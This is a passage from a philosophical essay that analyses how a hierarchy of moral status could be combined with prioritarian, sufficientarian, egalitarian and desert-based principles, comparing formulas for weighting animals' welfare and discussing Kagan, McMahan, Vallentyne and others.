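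Above γ = 1, the hierarchy is reversed, and the lower a being's status, the stronger its claim. At γ = 2, an insect with a status of 0.01 and the same welfare as the mouse would have a claim ten times as strong as the mouse's. A familiar prioritarian verdict requires a γ in this range. On Parfit's figures for Nagel's two children, the family should move to the city only if γ is above about 1.88. A prioritarian who wants that verdict and uses the inside weight to include animals will give them more priority than a unitarian would.

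Other concave curves have the same defect wherever they bend so sharply that reducing a being's adjusted welfare by one per cent raises the slope by more than one per cent. At those points, a small reduction in a being's status strengthens its claim.

The mistake is easy to make because s × w is a sensible quantity for another purpose. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied how to compare welfare across species, calls it status-adjusted welfare and proposes it as a measure that both unitarians and people who accept hierarchy can use. For a unitarian, every status is the same, so status-adjusted welfare is just welfare. For someone who accepts hierarchy, the mouse at welfare 9 has 0.9 units of status-adjusted welfare and the human at welfare 10 has 10. A one-unit benefit adds 0.1 to the total if it goes to the mouse and 1 if it goes to the human.

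Used in a simple sum, these numbers give the result a believer in hierarchy wants. They represent how much the mouse's welfare contributes to the value of the outcome, as in Kagan's own formula for the value of welfare. They do not represent how well off the mouse is, since discounting its welfare does not make its life worse for it. Priority depends on how well off a being is, so a prioritarian who puts status-adjusted welfare into g is treating the mouse as worse off just because its welfare counts for less.

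On a hierarchical view, a life may contribute little value because the being counts for less, and Kagan's condition does not allow that to be a reason for giving the being more priority. This is an objection to defending the inside weight as giving priority to beings whose lives contribute little value.

### Dividing by status

If multiplying by status makes the mouse look too badly off, dividing by it may seem the obvious correction. The mouse's welfare becomes 9/0.1, or 90, and the human's stays at 10. The priority function then treats the mouse as far better off than the human, which fits the thought that a mouse at 9 is doing well for a mouse.

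But g(w/s) on its own goes wrong when priority is mild. At γ = 1/2, the mouse's claim is 1.05 and the human's is 0.32. Dividing by s raises the mouse's level tenfold, from 9 to 90, but also turns a one-unit benefit into a ten-unit benefit. The curve for γ = 1/2 is still about a third as steep at 90 as at 9, so the larger benefit outweighs the drop in steepness. At γ = 2, the curve is only a hundredth as steep at 90 as at 9, and the mouse's claim falls to a tenth of what it was before the division.

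In the extreme case, γ = 0, nobody has priority and the score is the plain sum of w/s. A unit of mouse welfare would then count ten times as much as a unit of human welfare, which no one who believes in hierarchy could accept.

The relative level avoids this by multiplying by status after applying the priority function. Dividing welfare by status changes how well off the mouse appears, and multiplying by status afterwards restores the benefit to its proper size. We can think of a being of status s as a fraction s of an individual whose welfare is w/s. The mouse at 9 then counts as a tenth of an individual at 90. Ten such mice have 90 units of welfare in total and contribute as much to the score as one human at 90.

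The outside weight and the relative level meet Kagan's condition for every priority function, not just the power curves used here. With the outside weight, a mouse's claim is always s times that of a person with the same welfare. With the relative level, the value of a benefit to the mouse is the slope of g at w/s instead of at w. For any being with a status below 1, w/s is higher than w, and a strictly concave g has a lower slope there, so the mouse's claim is always weaker.

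### Weaker claims or a lower standard

These two formulas express different moral ideas. The outside weight suits someone who thinks that equal shortfalls matter differently depending on who suffers them. On this formula, a mouse at 9 and a person at 9 are equally badly off, but the mouse's being badly off matters a tenth as much.

Under the relative-level formula, the mouse and the person do not have equal shortfalls, because what counts as being badly off depends on status. A mouse at 9 is doing as well for its status as a person at 90. The formula gives equal weight to equal benefits for beings at the same relative level, whatever their status.

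The difference is clearest at γ = 0, when there is no priority. The outside weight then gives the sum of s × w, so the mouse's welfare counts for a tenth as much as a person's even though distribution is irrelevant. The relative level gives the sum of w, the ordinary utilitarian score. The relative level therefore uses status only to settle Kagan's question about distributive claims, while the outside weight also uses it to set the value of welfare. Someone who thinks that equal pains matter equally, whoever feels them, but cannot believe that contented mice have urgent claims, could accept the relative level and reject the outside weight.

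Kagan's remarks fit either formula. His statement that an animal has a "correspondingly weaker" claim than a person at the same level suggests a weight proportional to status. But his treatment of sufficientarianism, which Crummett summarises, is closer to the relative-level formula. He suggests setting the baseline for an adequate life lower for a mouse than for a human. A mouse could then be below the human baseline without having any complaint, and a mouse below its own baseline would have a smaller shortfall than a human at the same level.

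The choice of formula affects who gets priority. The next table shows, for each formula, the level at which the mouse's claim equals that of the human at 10. Below that level, the mouse comes first.

| Formula | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outside weight | 0.1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Inside weight | 1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Division only | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Relative level | 1 | 1 | 1 |

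A mouse's welfare cannot exceed 10 in this example, so an entry of 31.6 or 100 means that every mouse comes before the human. With the relative level, the claims are equal when the mouse is at 1, however strong the priority, because 1/0.1 is 10. With the outside weight, the stronger the priority, the better off the mouse can be and still come first, because the weight of status stays fixed at a tenth while a larger γ magnifies the effect of any difference in welfare. At γ = 10, the mouse would only have to be below 7.9.

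This is a serious problem for the outside weight, because Kagan's argument is also about people who are doing well. Suppose the person is at 80 and the contented mouse, with a status of 0.1, is at 9. At γ = 2, the person's claim is 0.000156 and the mouse's, after the status discount, is 0.00123, about eight times as strong. The mouse's claim is stronger than the person's whenever γ is above about 1.05. For the person's claim to be stronger at γ = 2, the mouse's status would have to be below about 0.013.

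According to Ouyang, Kagan thinks that animals' lower status means people don't have to spend most of their resources on them, whichever distributive principle is correct. Whether this lower status at least puts the comfortable person ahead of the contented mouse depends on the formula and the numbers. A prioritarian who uses the outside weight can put the person at 80 first while accepting either strong priority among people or a mouse status as high as 0.1, but not both.

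The relative level does better in this case. The mouse counts as being at 90 and the person is at 80, so the person comes first for any positive γ, but at γ = 2 the mouse's claim is still 79 per cent as strong. A mouse at 5, halfway up its range, would count as being at 50 and would come before the person. Some will find that as hard to accept as priority for the contented mouse. Kagan need not, since he allows that a mouse has a distributive claim if it is badly off for a being of its status, although a mouse halfway up its range is hardly a clear case.

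The result also relies on a convenient choice of status for the mouse. In this example a mouse's status is a tenth of a person's, and its best possible life is also a tenth as good, but status and capacity for welfare are different things, and the formula doesn't require them to match. If the mouse's status were 0.5, its relative level would be only 18, and at γ = 2 its claim would be about twenty times that of the person at 80. The relative level puts that person ahead of the contented mouse only if the mouse's status is below 9/80, or about 0.11. So the formula removes priority for contented animals only if their status is low roughly in proportion to their welfare, and Kagan would need a separate argument to show that it is.

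A claim such as "a mouse has a tenth of a person's status" therefore has no definite practical meaning until someone specifies a formula. At γ = 2, the relative level with a status of 0.1 gives exactly the same ranking as the outside weight with a status of 0.01. A philosopher who chose the number solely to fit intuitions about cases could use either formula and adjust s to suit. Kagan cannot adjust s so freely, because he thinks that a being's status depends on its psychological capacities. If those capacities fix the number, the choice of formula matters. It also matters to anyone who changes their mind about γ, since the two formulas stop agreeing when γ changes.

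### Applying status twice

Kagan thinks that status affects both distributive claims and the value of welfare, so he may want to include it twice. The simplest way is to start with the relative level, which adjusts only the distributive claim, and multiply the whole by s again. A being's contribution to the sum becomes

s × s × g(w/s),

and the value of a benefit is s^(1+γ) × w^(−γ).

At γ = 2, the mouse's claim drops to 0.0000123, so 810 mice at 9 would each have to gain one unit to match a one-unit benefit to the human at 10. The number would be 81 with the relative level alone and about eight with the outside weight alone. Milder priority reduces the gap, but even at γ = 1/2 it would take 30 mice.

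Using status in both ways is consistent, because the two uses concern different questions and someone who answers yes to both has a reason for each. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that Kagan is inclined to help the person when equal welfare is at stake. The second use of status supports this inclination. The relative level alone does not, since a mouse at 9 and a person at 90 have equally strong claims to a one-unit benefit. Multiplying by status again makes the person's claim ten times as strong.

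Even so, a badly off mouse can take priority over a comfortable person. At γ = 2, a mouse at 1 has a claim of 0.001, about six times that of the person at 80. The double adjustment therefore gives mice some weight, though it leaves out much that a unitarian would count.

Anyone who applies status twice should also reconsider the number. If 0.1 seemed right as a simple multiplier, using it again at γ = 2 reduces the mouse's claim to a thousandth of its unadjusted strength. To keep the overall reduction at a tenth, the mouse's status would have to be about 0.46. (Whether it is legitimate for the same mental capacities to count in several places is a further dispute.)

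Combining the outside weight with the inside weight is less successful. The contribution is then s × g(s × w), and the power of s in the value of a benefit is 2 − γ. At γ = 2 status drops out, and the mouse's claim returns to its unadjusted value of 0.0123. At γ = 3 a lower status strengthens the claim again. The extra multiplier only moves the point of reversal from γ = 1 to γ = 2. The formula still treats the status discount as if it made the being worse off, and no fixed discount on the outside can offset this at every strength of priority.

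### Discounts that depend on the size of the harm

So far, the value of a small benefit and the value of a large one have always depended on status to the same degree. Lloyd, who is himself a unitarian, points out that a believer in hierarchy need not accept this. He suggests a formula on which status makes almost no difference to trivial harms, such as a briefly stubbed toe, but a great deal of difference to serious ones. If h is the size of the harm and m is proportional to the victim's status, the badness of the harm is

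(1 + ε)^(m × h),

where ε is a small positive number.

If ε is 0.1 and m is 1 for a human and 0.1 for a dog, a harm of size 1 scores 1.10 for the human and 1.01 for the dog, which is nearly the same. A harm of size 50 scores about 117 for the human and 1.6 for the dog. As with the inside weight, status is inside the curve, but here it always works in the intended direction because this curve gets steeper as it rises, whereas a priority function gets flatter.

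The formula has a flaw, however. It gives a harm of size zero a score of 1, because any number to the power 0 is 1. Preventing the human's stubbed toe therefore improves the score by 0.10, and preventing the dog's improves it by about 0.0096. The human's toe still matters about ten times as much, just as it would if m multiplied the harm. The two harms look nearly equal only because both scores include the 1 that zero harm would receive.

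Scoring the absence of harm as zero would not help, because the slightest harm would then score at least 1, and a very large number of imperceptible harms would far too easily outweigh an agonising one. A better formula for Lloyd's purpose would be h + m × h²/10. A harm of zero scores zero, and a harm of size 1 scores 1.1 for the human and 1.01 for the dog. A harm of size 50 scores 300 for the human and 75 for the dog.

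Neither version gives priority to the worse off, since the score depends on the size of the harm and not on the victim's level. A prioritarian could replace the second s in the double adjustment with such a curve and keep the relative level for distributive claims. If the person and the mouse were at the same relative level, they would then count almost equally when little was at stake, and the person would count for more as the stakes rose.

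## Which rules of fair distribution survive the adjustment

Ordinary prioritarians accept Anonymity, the Pigou-Dalton principle and Separability. Separability still holds when status is added to the formula, but Anonymity and Pigou-Dalton no longer hold between beings of different status. The calculations below, which test the reconstructed formulas, are not from Kagan or his critics.

### Swapping and transferring welfare

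Suppose that the priority function is the natural logarithm, status enters as an outside weight, and a mouse has a status of 0.1. With a human at 20 and a mouse at 5, the score is

ln 20 + 0.1 × ln 5 ≈ 3.16.

If the human were at 5 and the mouse at 20, it would be

ln 5 + 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 1.91.

Both outcomes contain one being at 20 and one at 5, so Anonymity requires them to be equally good, but the formula ranks the first well above the second.

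Moving three units from the human to the mouse in the first outcome changes their levels to 17 and 8. The total is still 25, and the gap shrinks from 15 to 9. Pigou-Dalton counts this as an improvement, but the score drops to 3.04. The social choice paper *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) uses a weaker version of the principle, which requires only that such a transfer not make things worse. Even a utilitarian can accept this version, but the formula fails it too. Because of the outside weight, moving units from the mouse to the human raises the score until about 2.7 of the mouse's five units have been transferred, even though the human started out four times as well off.

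With a logarithmic priority function, the inside weight passes both tests, but only because status no longer affects the ranking. The relative level gives the same verdicts.

The adjustment changes nothing among beings of equal status. Two mice at levels 8 and 2 contribute 0.277 to the score whichever mouse is at which level, and moving three units from the better-off mouse to the other raises their contribution to 0.322. Status multiplies both mice's terms by the same number, so outcomes for mice are ranked as they are in ordinary prioritarianism. The same is true of humans if they all have the same status. A restricted form of Anonymity therefore survives, in which an outcome's value depends only on how many beings of each status are at each level.

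Separability survives in full. Suppose a dog with a status of 0.3 is at 15 throughout. It adds 0.81 to the score both before and after the three-unit transfer, so the transfer still lowers the total by 0.12. The drop would be the same if the dog were miserable, or if there were a million dogs. The formulas also satisfy the strong Pareto principle, which requires that an outcome improve whenever someone gains and nobody loses, so a benefit to a mouse always adds something to the score, however low the mouse's status.

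### Whether this is a cost

Anyone who accepts Kagan's condition in *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, that an animal has a weaker distributive claim than a person at the same level of welfare, has to give up Anonymity and Pigou-Dalton in their general form. Suppose a human and a mouse are both at 9 and one of them can gain a unit. Anonymity implies that it doesn't matter which of them gets it, but Kagan's condition favours the human. If the human were at 9.01, their claim should still be stronger, since such a small difference in welfare can hardly cancel the difference in status. Moving a tiny amount of welfare from the human to the mouse would then make the outcome worse, contrary to Pigou-Dalton.

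So the failures are not defects of a particular formula. A unitarian who cites them as an objection is mostly restating the disagreement. Kagan says much the same about the appeal to equal consideration of interests. The intuitive case for Anonymity is that it should not matter morally whether Ann or Ben is at 9. Someone who believes in hierarchy can agree, and add that a human and a mouse also differ in moral status.

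The arguments for these principles among humans also show why Separability fares better. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler argues for Anonymity and, more tentatively, Pigou-Dalton from the idea that how two outcomes compare should depend only on the size and weight of individuals' gains and losses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each individual has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them, and the strength of the claim may depend on how much they would gain and how well off they already are. The gain and the loss in a Pigou-Dalton transfer are equal, so if how well off individuals are matters at all, the worse-off individual has the stronger claim.

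That argument assumes that nothing else affects the strength of a claim. If status does, the human's higher status can outweigh the mouse's lower level of welfare, and the argument works only between beings of equal status. The argument for Separability is that it is hard to see why the welfare of unaffected individuals should strengthen or weaken anyone's claim. Status does not undermine this argument, because a being's status is a fact about the being itself.

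Some will think that hierarchy reverses what fairness requires. In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) considers species whose range of possible lifetime welfare is several orders of magnitude smaller than the human range. He suggests that fairness, if anything, calls for special consideration for these animals to make up for their lower natural capacity. His argument needs only the weaker claim that it would be unfair never to help them, however many could benefit and however little it would take. He compares never helping them to putting one healthy person's life ahead of any number of disabled people's lives.

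The status-adjusted formulas satisfy the weaker claim, because as long as a mouse's status is above zero, enough mice with something to gain will outweigh any benefit to a human. But the formulas that meet Kagan's condition are incompatible with the idea of compensation. They make a low natural capacity, when it goes with low status, a reason for less priority. The formal conditions cannot resolve this moral disagreement.

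Accepting a hierarchy of moral status does mean giving up one useful argument for prioritarianism. Adler and Holtug cite a theorem that a ranking of outcomes must be prioritarian if it satisfies the strong Pareto principle, Anonymity, Pigou-Dalton, Separability and Continuity, and treats two outcomes as equally good when everyone is equally well off in both. Continuity requires that sufficiently small changes in welfare never reverse a strict ranking. A unitarian who finds these conditions attractive can therefore derive the prioritarian formula from them.

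The restricted conditions do not single out one formula in this way, because all the formulas in the last section that combine status with a priority function satisfy Anonymity and Pigou-Dalton among equals, as well as Separability. These include the inside weight at γ = 2, which strengthens the mouse's claim tenfold. To rule it out, a believer in hierarchy needs a further condition that compares beings of different status.

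One candidate is a transfer principle for relative levels, which counts a transfer of welfare as an improvement if it goes from a being with a higher relative level to one with a lower relative level and doesn't reverse their order. In the opening example, the mouse's relative level is 50 and the human's is 20, so welfare should go to the human. Among additive formulas with smooth curves, only the relative level satisfies this principle in general, because the principle requires any two beings with the same w/s to have equally strong claims. The outside weight satisfies it only at the value of γ that makes the curve logarithmic.

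This would give the relative level a foundation similar to that of ordinary prioritarianism. But the new principle has to be convincing, and it departs from Parfit's view that a being's absolute level is what matters. It treats the mouse at 5 as better off than the human at 20, even though the mouse has much less welfare.

### How each formula would divide welfare

We can also compare the formulas by the division of a fixed amount of welfare that each ranks best. Suppose one human and one mouse share 110 units, and ignore any limit on the mouse's welfare. The score is highest when an extra unit would add the same amount to it whether the human or the mouse received it. Otherwise, moving some welfare to the one with the stronger claim would raise the score. The table shows how much the mouse would get under each formula.

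| Formula | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Outside weight | 1.1 | 10 | 26.4 |
| Inside weight | 10 | 55 | 83.6 |
| Division only | 100 | 55 | 26.4 |
| Relative level | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Status applied twice | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

With equal status, an even division of welfare is best under every strictly concave curve, so the strength of priority affects only how bad it is to depart from equality. With the relative level, the best division is also the same for every such curve, but shares are proportional to status instead of equal. The human gets 100 and the mouse 10, which makes the formula a prioritarian counterpart of proportional equality.

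With the outside weight, the ideal distribution depends on γ. The human should have 108.9 units at γ = 1/2, 100 at γ = 1 and 83.6 at γ = 2. As γ increases further, the division approaches 55 each. Someone who decided that poor humans deserve more priority over rich ones would therefore also have to give mice a larger share, although nothing about mice had changed. A defender of the outside weight might accept this, arguing that extreme priority for the badly off should eventually override status. But a status of 0.1 would then not determine by itself how unequal the ideal distribution is.

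The inside weight at γ = 2 gives the mouse 83.6 units and the human 26.4, reversing the shares under the outside weight.

Limits on what a mouse can enjoy make the disagreement smaller when welfare is plentiful. If the best possible mouse life has a welfare of 10, a unitarian prioritarian with 110 units to share would want to give the mouse 55 but could give it only 10. The human would get the other 100, which is the same division as under the relative level. With only 11 units, the limit doesn't matter, and the unitarian would give each of them 5.5. Under the relative level, the human would get 10 and the mouse 1. In this example, hierarchy of this kind makes a difference only when welfare is scarce.

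These shares are for individuals, so a group's total also depends on its size. If there were 110 units to divide among one human and 100 mice, the relative level would give the human 10 units and each mouse 1, so the mice would get 100 units between them. The human would get far more than the 1.1 units they would get under equal status. But in a world with many more mice than people, giving mice a status of 0.1 would not reserve most of the welfare for humans.

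### Lives below zero

The curves used so far do not cover an animal whose life contains more bad than good, because its welfare is below zero. Negative numbers have no real square root or logarithm, and −1/w jumps at zero from very large negative scores to very large positive ones. A prioritarian can instead use

g(w) = −e^(−0.1w),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm, about 2.718. This curve rises and flattens at every level, positive or negative.

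Suppose a human and a mouse are both at −5, and the mouse again has a status of 0.1. The mouse's claim is a tenth as strong as the human's under the outside weight, but about 90 times as strong under the relative level. This is because the relative level divides −5 by 0.1, so the mouse counts as being as badly off as a human at −50, where the curve is far steeper.

The next table shows the mouse's claim as a multiple of the claim of a human at the same level.

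| Level of both | Outside weight | Relative level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| −5 | 0.1 | 90 |

The relative level therefore meets Kagan's condition only above zero, because dividing by a status below 1 raises a positive number but lowers a negative one. The reversal occurs with every strictly concave curve, though the factor of 90 depends on the one chosen here. It becomes more severe as status falls. An insect at −5 with a status of 0.01 would count as being at −500, and its claim would be more than 10²¹ times as strong as the human's.

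If most animals have lives below zero, as Faria holds in her Uehiro Centre post, someone who adopted the relative level to avoid excessive demands on behalf of animals would give most animals much more priority than a unitarian does.

The outside weight has the opposite drawback, because it discounts the claims of animals in misery as much as those of animals that are content. Vallentyne's proposal also lets cognitive capacities affect distributive claims, and Faria objects that it would make the interests of humans with severe cognitive disabilities count for less. She thinks this is most clearly unacceptable when welfare is negative, because a being's interests should then be more pressing. The same objection applies to the outside weight if such humans have a lower status. The outside weight still does not always put humans first. On the exponential curve, the mouse with a welfare of −5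 has a stronger claim than any human with a welfare above about 18.

A compromise that uses the relative level above zero and the outside weight below it fails because a mouse's claim would suddenly become ten times weaker as its welfare fell below zero. A mouse at 1 would have more than three times as strong a claim as a mouse at −1, so the formula would violate Pigou-Dalton even among mice.

A better compromise uses the relative level above zero and ignores status below it. The two parts meet if we add 1 to the curve, so that g(0) = 0. A mouse at −5 then has the same claim as a human at −5, while a mouse at 5 has a much weaker claim than a human at 5. A mouse's claim still grows steadily stronger as its life gets worse, and Anonymity and Pigou-Dalton hold across species in any outcome where every life is below zero. Kagan would have to limit his condition to lives worth living, but he could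 then deny that contented mice have urgent claims without discounting the claims of miserable ones.

Some prioritarians go further and give suffering a separate role. Negative prioritarianism, as Animal Ethics describes it, gives reducing suffering total priority over promoting pleasure, and puts the suffering of the worse off first. Relieving a person's pain would then always come before raising a mouse from 9 to 10 by making its pleasant life more pleasant. But an animal may suffer within a life that is good overall, so this view draws the line in a different place from a formula that changes at zero.

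Any formula that treats lives above and below zero differently also requires us to know where zero is. In the notes to their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Adler and Holtug say they assume only that welfare numbers represent levels and differences. With the exponential curve, this is enough for ordinary prioritarianism when the population is fixed, because adding the same amount to everyone's welfare multiplies every term by the same factor. It is also enough for the outside weight, but not for the relative level, because there the factor would depend on status.

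The relative level is also very sensitive to small errors near zero. The difference between a life at 1 and a life at −1 changes the strength of a claim by a factor of about 1.2 for a human and by a factor of 7.4 for a mouse. The formula would therefore magnify any uncertainty about whether a typical wild animal's life is slightly better or worse than nothing.

### Whole lives and present moments

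A low status does not always offset the effect of a short lifespan. Suppose a mouse lives for two years and a human for eighty, and each gains one unit of welfare per year. At any given time the mouse is doing as well as the human, but its lifetime welfare is 2 and the human's is 80.

With equal status and a logarithmic curve, a prioritarian who looks at whole lives gives the mouse 40 times as much priority as the human. Giving the mouse a status of 0.1 reduces this to four times, under either the outside weight or the relative level. The human comes first only if the mouse's status is below 0.025. If we instead compare their welfare in the present year, their levels are equal, and any mouse status below 1 puts the human first. So a status low enough to solve Kagan's problem over one period may be too high over another.

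Lohmar notes that the mouse's years may also contain less welfare, for example because its pleasures are less intense. If each of the mouse's years contains half as much welfare as a human year, the human has twice as much welfare at a given time but 80 times as much over a lifetime, mostly because the human lives longer.

Measurements of welfare can hide this difference. Lohmar points out that Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges measure momentary welfare, whereas his definition covers whole lives. Putting momentary figures into a lifetime formula would leave out lifespan, making short-lived animals look much better off than the formula is meant to show.

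If status depends on psychological capacities, as it does for Kagan, it cannot easily correct for differences in lifespan. Two animals with similar minds and very different lifespans would have the same status but very different amounts of lifetime welfare, so the shorter-lived one would get priority even if both were equally content. If a mouse lived for eighty years, each as good as a human year, its relative level would be 800, and the formula would treat it as ten times as well off as the human. We can therefore use long-lived species to test whether the intuition about mice is really about status.

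Counting only present welfare avoids giving a contented mouse priority just because it will die young, but this view is hard to accept when applied to humans. It would put a fortunate person with a toothache ahead of someone who has been miserable for decades but is having a good afternoon. A prioritarian could count both lifetime and present welfare, but would then need to decide how much weight to give each.

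For animals, the choice between lifetime and present welfare can also determine whether welfare is above or below zero. A dog that has had a good life but is now in severe pain has positive lifetime welfare and negative present welfare. Under the relative level, the dog's low status greatly weakens its claim to relief if we use lifetime welfare, and greatly strengthens that claim if we use present welfare. Under the outside weight, the discount for status is the same either way, and only the ordinary priority for being badly off changes.

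## Other standards of a fair share for unequal beings

Under the relative-level formula, a mouse is badly off only if its welfare is low for a being of its status. Sufficientarians, egalitarians and desertists can make similar adjustments, and Kagan sketches some of them. McMahan and Vallentyne also want to avoid saying that a contented mouse is badly off, but they compare its welfare with the welfare a mouse could have had and leave status aside.

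### A lower baseline for a mouse

Kagan's version of sufficiency gives a mouse a lower baseline than a person. Suppose an adequate human life requires a welfare of 15 and baselines are proportional to status. A mouse with a status of 0.1 then needs only 1.5. A mouse at 2 has enough. More cheese might still benefit it, but its claim is no more urgent than that of a person at 16. A mouse at 1 falls short and has an urgent claim to another half unit. With a single baseline of 15, both mice would have urgent claims.

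A mouse below its own baseline also falls short by less than a human at the same level. At a welfare level of 1, the mouse is half a unit short and the human is 14 units short. No mouse whose life is worth living can be more than 1.5 units short, so any human below 13.5 has a larger shortfall than any such mouse. These comparisons depend on measuring shortfalls in units of welfare. If we measure them as fractions of the baseline, a mouse at 1 and a human at 10 are both a third short and have equally serious complaints.

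A being with a lower baseline can still have a strong claim. If beings below their baselines have absolute priority over those above, helping the mouse at 1 comes before helping a person at 16, however small the mouse's gain. A sufficientarian who cannot accept this has to give up absolute priority.

Baselines handle lives below zero fairly well, whereas the relative level goes wrong there. At −5, a human has a larger shortfall than a mouse, 20 units compared with 6.5. The difference stays at 13.5 units however bad the lives are, so status matters proportionately less as misery deepens. Crummett points out that this explanation of why a human's misery is worse than a mouse's needs a fairly high human baseline. If the human baseline were 1 and the mouse's 0.1, the shortfalls at −5 would be nearly the same, at 6 and 5.1.

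The position of the baselines therefore matters, but Kagan has no formula for setting them. He thinks psychological capacities explain why a dog needs more than a fish, but not how much either needs. He rejects the average life that people actually lead as a baseline, since everyone in a society might have more than enough or less than enough. He finds it plausible that a good enough life reasonably meets a person's basic needs, but admits that this leaves open what counts as meeting them reasonably. He falls back on judgements about particular lives, which he thinks we can make for animals as well as people.

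Crummett argues that whether we judge an animal to have had an adequate life depends on its lifespan as well as its mental capacity. We don't usually think that a mouse that dies at two has missed out on an adequate life. But if a zoo's Greenland sharks, which can live for centuries, died at two because of poor conditions, we would think that they had missed out on one. Little is known about the minds of these sharks, but if they are about as complex as those of mice, Kagan must give both animals the same baseline, so on his view at most one of these judgements is correct.

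A similar doubt arises about humans. If beings with human minds lived much shorter lives, they would probably think that the longest of those lives were good enough. If they were right, the human baseline would be much lower than we suppose, and many human lives that seem inadequate would be adequate. Kagan can hardly accept this, because his argument against unitarianism relies on our judgements about which distributions among humans are objectionable.

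### Equality and desert in proportion to status

Crummett mentions that Kagan makes analogous suggestions for the other principles. For equality, the natural analogue is that beings should have welfare in proportion to their status. A person at 80 and a mouse at 8 would then count as equally well off, and a mouse at 5 would be three units short. In the earlier example, with a mouse at 9 and a human at 10, the human has the complaint, because the human's proportional share of their combined welfare of 19 is about 17.3 and the mouse's is about 1.7.

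On an egalitarian standard, a being's shortfall depends on how others are doing. If the person at 80 fell to 40, a mouse at 5 would go from having three units too little to one unit too much, though its own life had not changed. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection therefore still applies, since harming people can remove a mouse's complaint.

A desert view can take account of status by holding that people deserve more welfare simply because they are people. If a person deserves 60 and a mouse 6, a mouse at 5 is one unit short of what it deserves and a person at 10 is 50 units short. A desert theorist who also thinks it bad for anyone to have more than they deserve would have to regret that the contented mouse is at 9. One who treats the deserved level only as a minimum would not, but the principle would then work much like a sufficiency baseline with a different justification.

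Persson denies in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality* that anyone deserves anything, and so would reject that justification. A defender could reply that this kind of desert is an initial claim to a certain level of welfare rather than a reward. Someone has this claim because they are a person, and their conduct can then raise or lower the level they deserve.

The next table gives a mouse's shortfall in units of welfare under each principle. It uses the baselines and deserved levels above, and the egalitarian column compares the mouse with a person at 80.

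| Mouse's welfare | Sufficiency | Equality | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | None | None |
| 5 | None | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 |

All three principles can explain why the contented mouse has no complaint. They differ on the mice at 5 and 2, whose lives are mediocre or poor for a mouse. Someone who wants to limit urgent claims to the worst-off mice has a reason to prefer sufficiency, though a higher baseline would narrow the difference.

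### McMahan's account of fortune

McMahan uses *fortune* to mean how a being's welfare compares with some standard. He argues that the Priority View and other principles concerned with how badly off someone is should apply to fortune, so a flourishing dog has no special claim, however low its welfare. He mostly discusses which standard to use.

Many people would say that the dog is flourishing because it is doing well for a dog. McMahan first rejects the simplest version of this idea, which compares a being with the average member of its species, because it implies that almost nobody was unfortunate in periods when almost everyone's life was short and brutal. A better version, the Species Norm Account, compares a being's welfare with the higher levels that the capacities typical of its species make possible.

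McMahan's main counterexample is an imaginary animal, the Superchimp. Genetic engineering gives this chimpanzee the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child, but after some years brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it then lives contentedly with other chimpanzees. It is doing well by the norm for its species, yet it seems to have suffered a serious misfortune. If Superchimps bred until they outnumbered ordinary chimpanzees, the norm would rise, and by that standard the ordinary ones would become unfortunate without any change in their own lives.

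He also considers comparing a being's welfare with what it could have had if born with the highest capacities possible for it. One difficulty is that different genes might have produced a different individual. If so, some people with a genetic disability could never have existed without it, so they would not count as unfortunate, while people with the same disability from another cause would. If genetic enhancement could improve minds without replacing one individual with another, the standard would count both animals and ordinary humans as unfortunate.

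Another thought experiment compares three people who all have about as much welfare as a contented dog. Bertrand Russell is in this state because of a stroke, and so is a man who had very limited intelligence before his stroke. The third person was born with limitations as severe as those the strokes caused. McMahan thinks that Russell is the most unfortunate and the third person the least. All three have the same welfare and belong to the same species, so the difference in how unfortunate they are must come from the capacities they have had.

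This suggests comparing a being's welfare with what its highest capacities so far make possible. But if brain damage permanently stops an infant's development, the infant still seems unfortunate, even though it has lost only the potential for higher capacities. McMahan therefore favours the Native Potential Account, which compares a being's welfare with what is possible given the highest capacities it has achieved or natively had the potential to achieve.

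He adds that losing capacities is worse than losing only the potential for them, which is why Russell is more unfortunate than the infant. He also holds that unrealised potential is a misfortune only if the being has lost it or failed to develop it when it could have, since otherwise every healthy baby would be in a terrible condition.

### Vallentyne's fraction and Morreale's scale

Morreale (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Animal Welfare*, quotes an example in which Vallentyne expresses fortune as a fraction of maximum welfare. If the maximum is 2 for mice and 200 for humans, a mouse at 1 and a human at 100 both have a fortune of 1/2, so an egalitarian about fortune has no reason to move resources from one to the other. Some humans would still owe something to some mice, and some mice's resources should go to humans, but most humans would not have to make large transfers to most mice.

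The fraction in this example uses the maximum for the species, and Vallentyne himself raises an objection to this choice. He imagines a human with a severe cognitive impairment whose innate potential is that of a normal mouse. He sees no reason why we should in principle be more morally concerned about this human than about the mouse. In her Uehiro Centre post, Faria describes his solution as making welfare relative to an individual's cognitive capacities, so the same standard would apply to the human and the mouse.

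Morreale again judges individuals relative to their species. She proposes scoring each one from 0, for a life not worth living, to 10, for a completely satisfying life, within the potential of its species. She suggests combining evidence about animals' pleasure and pain with observable goods such as adequate food and freedom to move.

On Morreale's scale, a mouse with a welfare of 1 out of a possible 10 gets the same score as a human with 10 out of 100. To justify putting the human first in such cases, she appeals to sympathy. She follows Christoph Lumer, who bases prioritarianism on the way people's compassion grows stronger the worse off someone is. She thinks that if people also feel more compassion for members of their own species, improvements in animals' lives may count for less.

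Her proposal therefore has two parts, a species-relative scale and a discount for animals. Sympathy is a doubtful basis for the discount because it varies so much. Many people feel more for their own dog than for a distant stranger, and some feel more for members of their own race. McMahan considers whether people may favour other humans, and finds sharing a species uncomfortably like sharing a race, since neither involves personal ties or shared values. He allows that sharing a species might justify some partiality, but doubts that it could justify much.

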